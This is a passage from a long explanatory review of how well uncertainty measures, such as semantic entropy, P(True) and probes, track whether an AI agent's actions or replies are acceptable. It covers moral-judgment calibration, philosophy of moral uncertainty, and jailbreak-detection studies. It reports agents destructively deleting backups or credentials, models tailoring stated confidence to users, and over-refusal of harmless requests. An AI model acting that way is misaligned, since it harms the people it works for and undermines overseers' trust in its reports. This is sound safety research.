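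Their consistency score is one minus the gap calculated above, with question wordings in place of judges. A model that picked an action with probability 0.05 under half the wordings and 0.95 under the others would score about 0.29. The score helps distinguish a model that is uncertain about the question itself from one whose answer depends on the phrasing. On the clear scenarios, three of OpenAI's small early models were confident under each wording but gave conflicting answers across wordings, while some small models from Google and BigScience were consistently unsure.

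Most of the 28 models chose the commonsense action in clear scenarios and were unsure in ambiguous ones. Seven, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had clear preferences even in the ambiguous scenarios, with an average entropy equivalent to an 80–20 split. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had given these models leanings that carried over to ambiguous scenarios. A year later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (2024) still described calibration in morally ambiguous scenarios as unstudied.

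Firm answers to the ambiguous scenarios were the exception among models in 2023 but have since become normal. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 of these scenarios and found that newer models mostly keep firmly to the moral rule at stake. They also asked 132 people about 20 of the scenarios. People's answers were close to evenly divided (between 30–70 and 70–30) on 60% of them. The Claude 4.5 and GPT models' answers were that evenly divided on at most 20%.

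A model has to be unsure about the right scenarios, not just unsure more often. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an old and small model, was undecided about as often as people were. But when Sauter and Schirmer sorted each answer into "break the rule", "keep it" or "ambiguous", the model matched the human result on only 30% of scenarios, so they attributed its indecision to noise. GPT-4o-Mini matched most often, at 65%, but scored badly on a measure that penalises confidence in actions people reject. If that measure uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model that answered 0.5 every time would have scored 0.69, better than all 22 models. The exact rankings don't mean much, because there were 20 scenarios and participants were told to go with their first intuition, but the difference in decisiveness is large enough to take seriously.

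A model can be confident about what is acceptable and still change its answer. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 had firm preferences in the basic scenarios, but often reversed them when the researchers spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule or described someone's suffering more vividly.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with 51,776 human judgements on 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. For each dilemma, it queried each model as many times as there were human judgements, then compared how often the model and the people called the behaviour acceptable. The shares were close when nearly everyone agreed. When people were almost evenly split, GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points on average, roughly as if they had split 84–16 where people split 50–50. They often gave the same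 verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable". Pooling answers from several models only reduced the error to about 30 points.

Forum commenters choose which posts to answer, so they are not a random sample of any population. They also judged the original posts, whereas the models read rewritten versions with signs of the forum removed. These differences may cause some of the error, but they do not obviously explain why it grows so much as consensus falls. Part of the reason may be that the models cited a narrower range of values in their written reasons than people did. The ten values that models cited most often made up 81.6% of all their mentions of values, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. When Russo and colleagues prompted models with sets of values sampled from human answers, alignment improved by 64.3%.

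Training may be part of the cause. In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested 30 open models on factual and opinion questions, but not moral ones. The models' uncertainty correlated weakly to moderately with people's. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions weakened that correlation and worsened their calibration. Human-like uncertainty was easier to detect in the models' internal activations than in their output probabilities, so a model that sounds sure may still partly represent that uncertainty internally.

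A model that gives the same answer every time might still be able to predict that people would disagree about it, just as someone can firmly oppose assisted suicide and know that the public is divided. Ni and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict human disagreement on several tasks, and *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the models generally struggled. So when a model repeats one moral verdict twenty times, a developer can't conclude that people agree with the verdict, or that the model could predict their disagreement if they didn't.

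### Should moral uncertainty change what one does?

Philosophers disagree about what the torn reviewer should do if the decision can't wait. MacAskill and colleagues think moral uncertainty should affect a choice in much the same way as uncertainty about facts does. In one of their cases, a doctor has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. The doctor thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

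| Option | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Value if only humans count | Value if both count equally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the drug to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All of the drug to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is wrong on both moral views, since each rates another option higher. But it is only slightly wrong, while each alternative risks a serious wrong, and MacAskill and colleagues think choosing one of those would be reckless. Their default rule is to pick the option with the highest average value, weighting each moral view by how likely one thinks it is. They accept that "ought" then has two levels, what the true moral theory requires and what a person ought to do while unsure which theory is true.

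Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, calls this kind of view Uncertaintism and rejects it. Her main argument concerns blame:

1. If Uncertaintism is true, someone who is certain of a false moral view ought to act on it, and is not to blame for doing so.
2. But people who do terrible things out of sincere moral conviction are to blame for them.
3. So Uncertaintism is false.

Harman's example for the second premise is Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its money. She admits that the premise is controversial, but she thinks that blaming Max only for forming such beliefs understates his guilt, because he knows that he is killing innocent people.

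Harman proposes, in place of Uncertaintism, that what people should do usually depends on their beliefs about ordinary facts and on what is actually right. Bob, for example, has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After hearing some speeches, he is 10% sure that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. Under the averaging rule, Bob should break his promise if teaching her is wrong enough on the speaker's view, but Harman thinks he should obviously teach her.

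For anyone designing a decision rule, Bob's case is more troubling than Max's because it doesn't depend on a theory of blame. If a rule weighs severity, the view that condemns an action most harshly can determine the result, even if the arguments for that view are poor. In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, Sepielli (2017) replies that Uncertaintists can avoid such results by using the confidence a person ought to have on the evidence, which may differ from the confidence they do have. Bob could then largely ignore the speeches if they gave him no good reason for his 10%. This repair seems reasonable, but someone still has to work out how much confidence the evidence supports.

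Brian Weatherson (2014), whose argument Harman summarises, objects to related views on different grounds. He argues that it is implausible that people should play safe when they are unsure what is good for them, as opposed to unsure what will happen, and that moral uncertainty is more like uncertainty about what is good for them. For example, someone who slightly suspects that only scholarship makes a life go well is not obviously foolish to spend the evening with friends. Weatherson also thinks that this kind of hedging makes a fetish of morality, because it aims at avoiding wrongdoing as such, whereas a good person cares about things like other people's welfare. MacAskill and colleagues regard the fetishism charge as the strongest objection to their project.

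### Predicting a majority verdict

A developer might tell a judge model to set morality aside and predict whether most of a panel would accept the deletion. That is a factual question, so both sides of the dispute can agree on the answer, and the developer can check it by having the panel vote. MacAskill and colleagues point out that nobody can directly test confidence in fundamental moral claims by counting how often it proves right, because such truths do not vary from case to case. The best substitute they offer is to see whether people later change their minds.

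The two sides would use the prediction differently. On MacAskill and colleagues' view, a 0.98 probability that the majority accepts the deletion is not the probability that the deletion is right, and it leaves out how wrong the minority thinks the deletion is. Suppose 60% of reviewers consider it a small convenience, worth 1, while 40% consider it a serious wrong, worth −10. If the model treats those shares as its own confidence in the two views, the average value of deleting is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so the model should leave the folder alone. Vote shares are a crude substitute for confidence because they also reflect carelessness and shared bias. Even so, a model built on this view would need the full split and the strength of the objections, which a majority label does not include.

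Harman thinks the panel's verdict matters mainly as evidence about ordinary facts. In another of her cases, Betsy must decide whether to press a button without knowing what it does. An adviser whose moral views Betsy knows to be sound thinks there is a 10% chance that pressing it is gravely wrong. Betsy should not press it, because the adviser's doubt suggests that the button might kill someone. Similarly, a prediction that sensible reviewers would reject an action may be a sign that the folder holds something irreplaceable.

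This works only if the reviewers' values are sound. Harman also describes Bernard, an American slaveholder of the early 1800s who, like every slaveholder in his community, beats enslaved people when he thinks they have not worked hard enough. A model could be almost perfectly calibrated in predicting that a panel of Bernard's neighbours would approve. On Harman's view, their approval would give Bernard no reason to beat anyone. MacAskill and colleagues warn that culture and self-interest bias moral judgement, and they would not treat the neighbours' approval as settling the matter either.

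## What uncertainty methods for question answering measure

Predicting a panel's verdict is a factual task, so a developer would naturally start with existing methods for estimating how sure a language model is of its facts. These methods can also produce a number for an action, such as deleting the backup folder, but what the number measures depends on the method.

Token probabilities, semantic entropy and most ensembles measure how easily the same model or a similar one could have produced a different output. Self-assessed probabilities, stated confidence and probes estimate the answer to a yes-or-no question. A developer can change that question from "Is this answer correct?" to "Would the overseer accept this action?"

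| Method | What it needs | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood, token entropy | One run, with token probabilities | How open the choice of words was |
| Semantic entropy | Several runs, usually fewer than 20 | How widely the answers spread over different meanings |
| Ensemble | Several models, or several versions of one | How far the models disagree |
| Self-assessed probability, or P(True) | One extra question, with token probabilities | Whether a proposed answer is true |
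| Stated confidence | One extra question | Whatever the question asks about |
| Probe | Internal activations and labelled examples | Whatever the labels record |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Sequence likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. In logarithms, for an output s and a prompt x,

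log p(s | x) = Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x).

If each token in a five-token delete command has a probability of 0.9, the command's likelihood is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. A ten-token command with the same probability per token has a likelihood of 0.35. To avoid penalising outputs for length, researchers often average the log-probabilities instead of adding them, which gives both commands a per-token probability of 0.9. In 2023, *Semantic Uncertainty* noted that this correction had worked in practice but had little theoretical justification.

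Token entropy also takes in the tokens that the model could have written but didn't. At position t it is

Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log₂ pₜ(v),

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. Averaging over positions gives one score for the output.

Sequence likelihood is the probability that the model writes a given string exactly. An agent that can write a delete command correctly will give its tokens high probability whether the folder holds junk or the only copy of the accounts. The probabilities of the first few tokens carry some information about the choice of action, since the model could have started a question to the principal instead. But an agent that always goes ahead without asking will give those tokens high probability too.

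Researchers validate these scores by checking whether wrong answers receive higher uncertainty scores than right ones, and the results depend heavily on the task. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, found that average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.71 for detecting errors in school mathematics, but only 0.60 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that play on popular misconceptions. In mathematics, answer length alone did better, with an AUROC of 0.85, probably because the model writes more when a problem is hard.

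### Semantic entropy in both directions

"France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" are different strings, so a model that hesitates between them looks uncertain at the level of tokens even though it is sure of the fact. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the sampled answers by meaning first. In the 2023 version, a small language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. The score is then the entropy across groups,

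SE = −Σ꜀ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the total probability of group c. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 1.36 bits before grouping and 0.47 bits after. A simpler version uses the share of samples in each group as p(c).

Suppose a developer samples the disk-cleaning agent's next action ten times. In one case, the agent chooses to delete the backups all ten times. In the other, it chooses each of five actions twice: emptying the trash, clearing the browser cache, removing old installers, compressing logs and deleting duplicate downloads. The principal would be happy with any of these five.

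| Ten sampled actions | Groups | Semantic entropy | Chance that the action is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All delete the backups | 1 | 0 bits | 0.24 |
| Two each of five harmless clean-ups | 5 | log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits | 0 |

An alarm set at 1 bit would stop the harmless clean-ups and let the deletion through. Semantic entropy measures the spread of the samples correctly in both cases, but its formula has no term for how good or bad each group is. If the five harmless clean-ups were five different ways of destroying the accounts, the score would still be 2.3 bits. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) makes a related criticism of using the measure in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. Because the score is unconnected to reward, training that gives less weight to prompts with varied answers also loses many of the prompts the model could learn most from.

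Both errors also occur with ordinary questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) built 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single correct answer, another had several (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third left out so much context that the only sensible response was to ask what the user meant. The researchers tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models. They scored each method on a scale where 0 was no better than rejecting answers at random and 1 was as good as rejecting all the wrong answers before any right ones.

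Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one answer and 0.43 on those with several. A model that divides its probability evenly among N equally good answers has an uncertainty of log N, even though any of those answers would be correct. When the researchers mixed vague questions with the single-answer ones, semantic entropy scored 0.44, because the models' uncertainty was too low on the vague questions. The models almost never asked for clarification and consistently answered one interpretation, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for questions they got wrong. Averaged over the five models, all 16 methods did worse in both conditions than on single-answer questions alone, although for two of the models some methods did slightly better on questions with several answers.

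"Free up some disk space" is similarly vague. An agent that always takes it to mean "delete whatever is large and old" will have low semantic entropy. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes measuring the spread of possible interpretations instead of answers, which would at least include "delete only obvious junk" among them. This method detected ambiguity better than answer-based methods, but its average AUROC was only 0.63.

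The grouping step is also harder for actions. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, show that it often fails even for trivia questions. The usual implication-checking model gave pairs of correct answers an average similarity of only 0.29 when one was much longer than the other. A general-purpose text encoder gave 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact. Training a model to recognise when two answers state the same fact raised the best average AUROC from 0.68 to 0.76.

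Whether two outputs state the same fact is the wrong comparison for actions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that two different database queries can return the same result, while two identical commands can have different effects if something has changed in between. For example, if someone makes a second copy of the backups on Monday night, deleting the backups is safe on Tuesday but was not safe on Monday. A developer could instead group actions by whether they are acceptable, but whoever sorts them must already know which ones are.

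### Disagreement between models

A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a semantic entropy of zero. A natural response is to ask other models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measure three quantities from the text of the answers alone:

- within-model uncertainty = 1 − the average similarity between a model's own answers
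- total uncertainty = 1 − the average similarity between its answers and those of a set of models
- between-model uncertainty = total uncertainty − within-model uncertainty

One study treats variation among a single model's answers as aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement between models as epistemic, since disagreement reflects doubt about whether the chosen model is the right one to rely on. Using five open models and ten tasks, it compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of the five. Total uncertainty, which combines both kinds, identified wrong answers better than variation within one model did. A larger language model judged which answers were wrong. Disagreement between models was most useful where a model's own answers were most consistent. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation, disagreement was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

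This is an improvement for factual questions, and it was most informative on tasks with a unique correct answer, but freeing disk space has no unique correct answer. The between-model uncertainty is high if each model chooses a different harmless clean-up, and zero, as semantic entropy was, if they all delete the backups. Agreement on a bad action is plausible, since an ensemble of the three coding agents that destroyed the credentials in Qu and colleagues' test would have been unanimous.

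### Why samples have become more alike

Methods that rely on sampling have a further problem, which is that training after the initial stage tends to make a model's answers less varied. Part of this training uses preferences: people or other models compare answers, and the training makes the preferred ones more likely. In a common version, developers give each answer y a reward r(y) and penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour. The ideal result is

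p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose a model is equally likely to delete old backups or to ask about them, and raters slightly prefer the quick result, by a reward of 0.3. With β at 0.1, the odds of deleting rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, and its probability goes from 50% to 95%. Before training, all ten of ten samples would delete the backups about 0.1% of the time. Afterwards they would do so about 62% of the time, although the model has learned nothing new about the backups.

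*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) observed this kind of concentration during reinforcement learning, as the entropy of the first token fell steadily and the sampled answers became more similar. A tuned model may even settle on its subject before it writes anything. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) studied prompts such as "Think of a food" and reported that this early commitment lowers semantic entropy.

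Liu measured how the loss of variety affects uncertainty estimates. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, all ten answers fell into a single group 1.0% of the time for the untuned Qwen3-14B and 28.5% of the time for the tuned version. Semantic entropy is always zero when all the answers fall into one group, so on those questions it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The rate varies a lot between tuned models, and was 5.5% for a Llama model and 1.0% for a Mistral model. It also depends on answer length. In a smaller test with Qwen3-14B, the rate fell from 32% to 8% when Liu allowed 200 tokens instead of 40.

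Those figures come from grouping answers by overlapping letters. When Liu grouped them by implication, as *Semantic Uncertainty* does, all the answers fell into one group for only 6% to 9% of questions, but semantic entropy still had an AUROC of about 0.51. Loss of variety therefore can't fully explain why semantic entropy failed on these questions. The grouping model may also have put paraphrases of the same answer in different groups, a weakness that Hoche and colleagues found.

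Preference training is not always the main cause either. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with releases from every stage of training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and estimated how many were effectively different. The number fell from about 3.4 in the untuned model to 1.8 in the finished ones.

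In the version trained to reason step by step, learning to imitate examples from two other models removed 62% of the original variety, and preference training removed another 4 percentage points. In the general-purpose version, whose examples came from more sources, imitation removed 38% and preference training another 23 points. Models trained with reinforcement learning without either of these stages kept 93% of the original variety.

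Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. When Karouzos and colleagues looked at correct answers alone, 38% of the decline remained on one coding test and 83% on a test of following instructions. If an agent's actions varied less, harmless clean-ups would set off fewer false alarms, because the agent would tend to pick the same one each time. But its consistent bad habits would also get an uncertainty score of zero more often.

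### Asking about acceptability instead

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to ask the model directly about one particular action. In 2022, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, introduced a method called P(True). The model first proposes an answer. It then sees the question and the proposed answer together, and the researcher reads off the probability it gives to the token "True":

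P(True) = p("True" | question, proposed answer).

The larger models in that study were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format, and P(True) gave encouraging results on open questions. The method worked better when the model saw several of its own samples before assessing one of them. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before proposing one, but the predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. More recently, Liu found an AUROC of only 0.61 for P(True) on 200 school mathematics problems.

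The agent in the running example should give "True" a probability of 0.99 for the statement "This command deletes the folder" and 0.76 for "The principal would accept this deletion". The procedure is the same for both statements, and it doesn't matter whether ten samples would all have deleted the folder. A developer could also ask separately whether a second copy exists and whether the principal wants every backup kept, then combine the answers as in the sum for P(unacceptable).

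Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so researchers often ask the model to state its confidence as a number or in words. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 publications on this approach, tested five commercial models, and found calibration errors of up to 44%. The models' expressions of uncertainty also changed with the conversation and the subject. Words are hard to interpret because people use "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. Lin and colleagues add that models favour high, round numbers and can adjust their reports to what the user seems to want. The numbers can also be unstable. Mythos 5, for example, gave a 5% probability that the internet was real, then quickly retracted it.

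In the trivia experiments of *Why Don't You Know?*, stated confidence worked very well for GPT-4.1 on questions with one valid answer, scoring 0.86, but scored only 0.43 for a small Llama model. The average across the five models fell from 0.61 on these questions to 0.26 on questions with several valid answers, the largest fall of any method. The models were nominally asked how confident they were that their answers were correct, and extra valid answers should not have caused such a fall if their stated confidence tracked correctness. So asking a model about acceptability instead doesn't guarantee that its number will track acceptability.

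Training can make stated confidence much better calibrated. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, first calculated the spread S of a model's sampled answers. They converted it to a probability of error with Platt scaling,

p = 1/(1 + e^−(AS + B)),

choosing A and B to fit answers already marked right or wrong. Then they rewarded the model for stating an uncertainty close to p. The ECE fell from 42% to 7.2% on trivia, and from 32% to 3.2% on mathematics problems, which were not part of the training.

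This recipe would not work for conduct if we only replaced the right-or-wrong marks with an overseer's verdicts. When all the samples agree, S is 0, so p is 1/(1 + e^−B) whatever the action is. If an overseer rejects 10% of the actions that an agent chooses consistently, the model will learn to output 10% both for deleting the backups and for emptying the trash.

Jenane and colleagues also tested a reward that doesn't involve the spread at all. If the model states an uncertainty u, and z is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the reward is

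R = 1 − (u − z)².

The model's average reward is highest when it states the true probability of error. If z recorded whether the overseer rejects the action, the average reward would be highest when the model states the true probability of rejection. This method was the weaker one in the experiment, although its objective seems right for acceptability. Its ECE was 15.7% on trivia and 33% on the mathematics problems, slightly worse than the untrained model's. Calibration may therefore not carry over to new tasks, even with the right labels.

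Probes avoid words altogether. A typical probe takes the model's internal activations h while it processes an answer and calculates

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. It adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. The early work, up to 2024, mainly trained probes on whether statements were true or questions answerable. Another kind of probe learned to predict semantic entropy from a single run. If it works perfectly, it will return zero for an agent that always deletes the backups. To estimate acceptability, a probe needs labels that record whether someone accepted the action. Among the 120 papers at the core of their survey, Lin and colleagues found no study that tested whether a probe trained on factual questions can predict which of an agent's actions are correct. They describe this as a gap in the research,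 which is not evidence that it can't be done.

Ensembles can work this way too, if each member estimates the probability that a given action is acceptable. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal and Nikolenko, 2026) uses several lightly modified copies of one model and records the lowest and highest probabilities they give each answer. The system commits to an answer only if its lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every alternative. If the estimates for "acceptable" range from 0.45 to 0.90, those for "unacceptable" go up to 0.55, so the system leaves both answers open. If they range from 0.70 to 0.82, it commits to "acceptable". This rule is reasonable for choosing between two answers but reckless for deciding whether to delete something, since even the highest estimate leaves an 18% chance that the deletion is unacceptable.

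### The shortage of labels

These methods could estimate acceptability without new mathematics, but they would need a large set of actions with trustworthy verdicts. Trivia questions have reference answers, so researchers can mark thousands of responses automatically. *Why Don't You Know?* used GPT-5 to mark responses against the reference answers, and Jenane and colleagues did much the same with a smaller OpenAI model. There is no reference answer for whether a particular company can do without its old backups. The right verdict also varies between principals, unlike the answer to a trivia question.

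Checking the probabilities takes many verdicts. Suppose a model rates 100 actions 76% likely to be acceptable and is exactly right. The share that the overseer accepts could easily fall anywhere from 68% to 84% by chance. Narrowing that margin to about four points takes about 400 verdicts for that one level of confidence. Low risks are even harder to check, because a developer would expect one rejection among 100 actions if the true risk were 1% and three if it were 3%, a difference too small to tell the two risks apart.

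Validation is difficult even when the only question is whether an agent will succeed at its task. Lin and colleagues recorded four models working on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

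## Whether those measures flag unacceptable behaviour

Researchers have tested these measures on unsafe replies, violated instructions, models corrupted by bad training, and agents that failed at their tasks. The results range from near-perfect detection to worse than guessing. The most impressive result, from 2024, may have less to do with harm than it seems.

### Unsafe replies from Llama 2

*Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, by Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, includes a safety experiment on three small models from Meta's Llama 2 family (2023). One was the base model, which had only learned to predict text. Another, Vicuna, had learned from example conversations to follow instructions. The third had learned through preference training to refuse harmful requests. The researchers gave all three models two sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful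 replies. AttaQ consists of hostile questions, while each AutoDAN prompt combines a malicious request with a jailbreak, which is text intended to get round a model's safety training.

They then tested whether they could use uncertainty to identify the unsafe replies. The last three columns of the table below give the AUROC for each of three warning signs: an unlikely reply, a wide spread of meanings, and many words like "perhaps".

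| Model | Prompts | Safe replies | Likelihood | Semantic entropy | Hedging words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | AttaQ | 7.4% | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Base | AutoDAN | 9.0% | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Instruction-tuned | AttaQ | 54.1% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Instruction-tuned | AutoDAN | 11.5% | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Preference-trained | AttaQ | 92.1% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Preference-trained | AutoDAN | 92.5% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.41 |

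In the preference-trained model, unsafe replies tended to be the unlikely ones. In the other two, most results were near chance or below it. Hedging words had identified unanswerable questions fairly well (AUROC 0.75), but the preference-trained model didn't hedge more when it wrote something harmful.

Rejecting the least likely 10% of the preference-trained model's replies raised the share of safe ones from 92.5% to 99.4% on AutoDAN and from 92.1% to 95.1% on AttaQ. For every 100 AutoDAN replies, the filter rejected about 7 of the 7.5 unsafe ones, along with 3 safe ones. On AttaQ it rejected only about 3.5 of the 7.9 unsafe ones, and most of the replies it rejected were safe. Tomani and colleagues concluded that preference training makes a model's uncertainty more informative about safety.

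### Harm, or departure from a stock refusal?

Another explanation is that likelihood detects departures from a refusal template. When a preference-trained model receives a malicious request, the safe reply is nearly always a refusal, and refusals are formulaic. Once a reply begins "I'm sorry, but I can't", the rest is largely predictable. A harmful reply can take many forms, so any particular version is unlikely, and the same is true of a poem or a cake recipe. This would also explain why the other two models showed so little signal, since neither had been trained to refuse in the same way.

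Response length may add to the effect. The study's likelihood score isn't corrected for length, so a 200-token set of instructions scores as far less likely than a 10-token refusal, even if the model gave every token the same probability.

Another worry is that the main safety labels came from keyword matching, which counts a reply as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase. A harmless reply without such a phrase would be mislabelled as unsafe. This didn't happen on AutoDAN, where the keyword labels exactly matched the majority verdicts of three people who judged each reply. But this also means that the safe replies and the refusals were the same replies, so we can't tell from the AutoDAN result whether the measure detects safety or refusal.

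The results on AttaQ depended heavily on the labeller. When Tomani and colleagues labelled replies with Llama Guard, a guard model, instead of keywords, the AUROC of likelihood for the preference-trained model rose from 0.78 to 0.98. Semantic entropy fell from 0.77 to 0.52, and hedging words rose from 0.51, about chance, to 0.92. Llama Guard had labelled every AutoDAN reply safe, including those that people judged unsafe. If it missed as many on AttaQ, the new figures were computed from very few replies labelled unsafe.

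In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a measure that does correct for length. They made 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four newer models and compared average entropy per token. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.48 in safe replies and 1.16 in harmful ones, and the other three models also had lower entropy in safe replies. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.66 to 0.76, which is better than chance but far below 0.99.

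Shen and colleagues think the gap shows that models "know" when to refuse. Yet their own account of how it arises is close to the template explanation. They describe a trained model's reply o to a harmful question q as a mixture of refusal templates r,

P(o | q) ≈ Σᵣ αᵣ P(o | r),

where αᵣ is the weight of each template. Each template allows little variation, so the mixture has low entropy.

Shen and colleagues then rewarded models for low entropy, without using any safety labels. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of resisting attacks rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. Rewarding high entropy lowered it to 72.1%, and random rewards hardly changed it. So low entropy and refusal go together on this kind of prompt. But they also report that a model became more conservative as training went on and sometimes refused harmless questions. We would expect this if the reward favoured refusals whether or not the request was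 harmful.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the form of a reply independently of its harmfulness.

| Reply | Uncertainty if the measure tracks harm | Uncertainty if it tracks departure from a template |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal of a harmful request | Low | Low |
| Harmful answer in free wording | High | High |
| Harmless answer in free wording | Low | High |
| Harmful answer in stock wording | High | Low |

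The Llama 2 experiment compared only the first two kinds of reply, for which the predictions agree. The last kind could come from a model trained to give one dangerous piece of advice in a fixed sentence. People should label the replies, and all four groups should have similar lengths. Harmless answers in free wording are especially important for testing an agent, because its acceptable outputs are mostly commands and reports. If the template explanation is right, an alarm tuned on AutoDAN would go off during the agent's ordinary work.

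In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) measured entropy while three open models read harmful and harmless prompts, before any reply. Average entropy barely separated the two kinds of prompt. The trend in entropy was more useful. To calculate it, the researchers recorded whether entropy rose or fell from the earlier to the later token in every pair, then averaged the results. Entropy tended to fall over harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but to rise in Gemma, so they had to choose separately for each model whether a rising or falling trend would flag a prompt as harmful. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker at the output.

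The separation shrank considerably when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones in style, which suggests that part of the signal came from style. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions, not trained to refuse, so a conflict between a harmful request and a learned refusal probably did not cause the separation.

Refusing isn't always acceptable. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that a well-defended model may accept a safe request and refuse a near-identical paraphrase. A measure that treats a fluent refusal as a sign of good conduct would not flag the second response as a mistake.

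Semantic entropy has a related problem when it is used to detect attacks rather than harmful replies. A well-trained model refuses most attacks every time, so its samples agree and the score stays low. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts to have AI carry out research on its own. One began as a test of semantic entropy for detecting jailbreaks and became a study of why the method failed. According to Trehan, who was on the team, the resulting paper is subtitled "Why Stronger Alignment Can Break Black-Box Jailbreak Detection".

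### Breaking an instruction

Harm is hard to label, but compliance with some instructions is easy to check. If a user asks for a summary of the solar system that names no planets, a short program can check the response for planet names. The instruction sets a written standard for what is acceptable, and an accurate summary can still violate it.

Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, first tested four fairly small models from 2023 and 2024 on an existing benchmark of 541 such prompts. They compared likelihood and entropy measures with the models' own assessments, including their answers when asked directly whether the reply followed the instructions. Most AUROCs were between 0.43 and 0.57. The best, 0.61, came from sequence probability in the larger Llama 2 model, but a version corrected for length scored 0.44. Replies that broke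 an instruction tended to be longer, so the 0.61 was probably due to length. Length isn't a reliable sign of a broken instruction in general, because for some kinds of instruction the correct replies were longer.

The models' stated confidence also conflated a reply's quality with whether it was allowed. On a scale from 0 to 9, one model gave an average of 7.4 to good replies that broke the instruction and 7.0 to poor replies that followed it. An agent could similarly be confident in a command that deletes the wrong folder because the command is written correctly.

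Heo and colleagues built a new benchmark to remove these confounders. In one set, GPT-4 wrote replies of similar length that followed the instructions, broke them clearly, or broke them subtly. For example, if a user asks for a short résumé containing the words "friends" and "Hanson", a clear violation leaves out both words and a subtle one includes only "Hanson". A second set used natural replies of varying length from five models. In both sets, the researchers kept only replies that GPT-4 rated highly for quality. The ranges below are across the four models.

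| Measure | Clear violations | Subtle violations | Natural replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.42–0.48 | 0.47–0.52 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Perplexity (likelihood corrected for length) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.42–0.52 |
| Token entropy | 0.43–0.57 | 0.46–0.57 | 0.46–0.51 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64–0.71 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.48–0.53 |
| Self-assessed probability, normalized | 0.54–0.72 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.51–0.56 |
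| Probe | 0.72–0.79 | 0.51–0.58 | 0.61–0.72 |

Sequence probability worked only where the length of the text could have contributed to the result. The likelihood measures were at some disadvantage here because the models had not written most of the text they scored.

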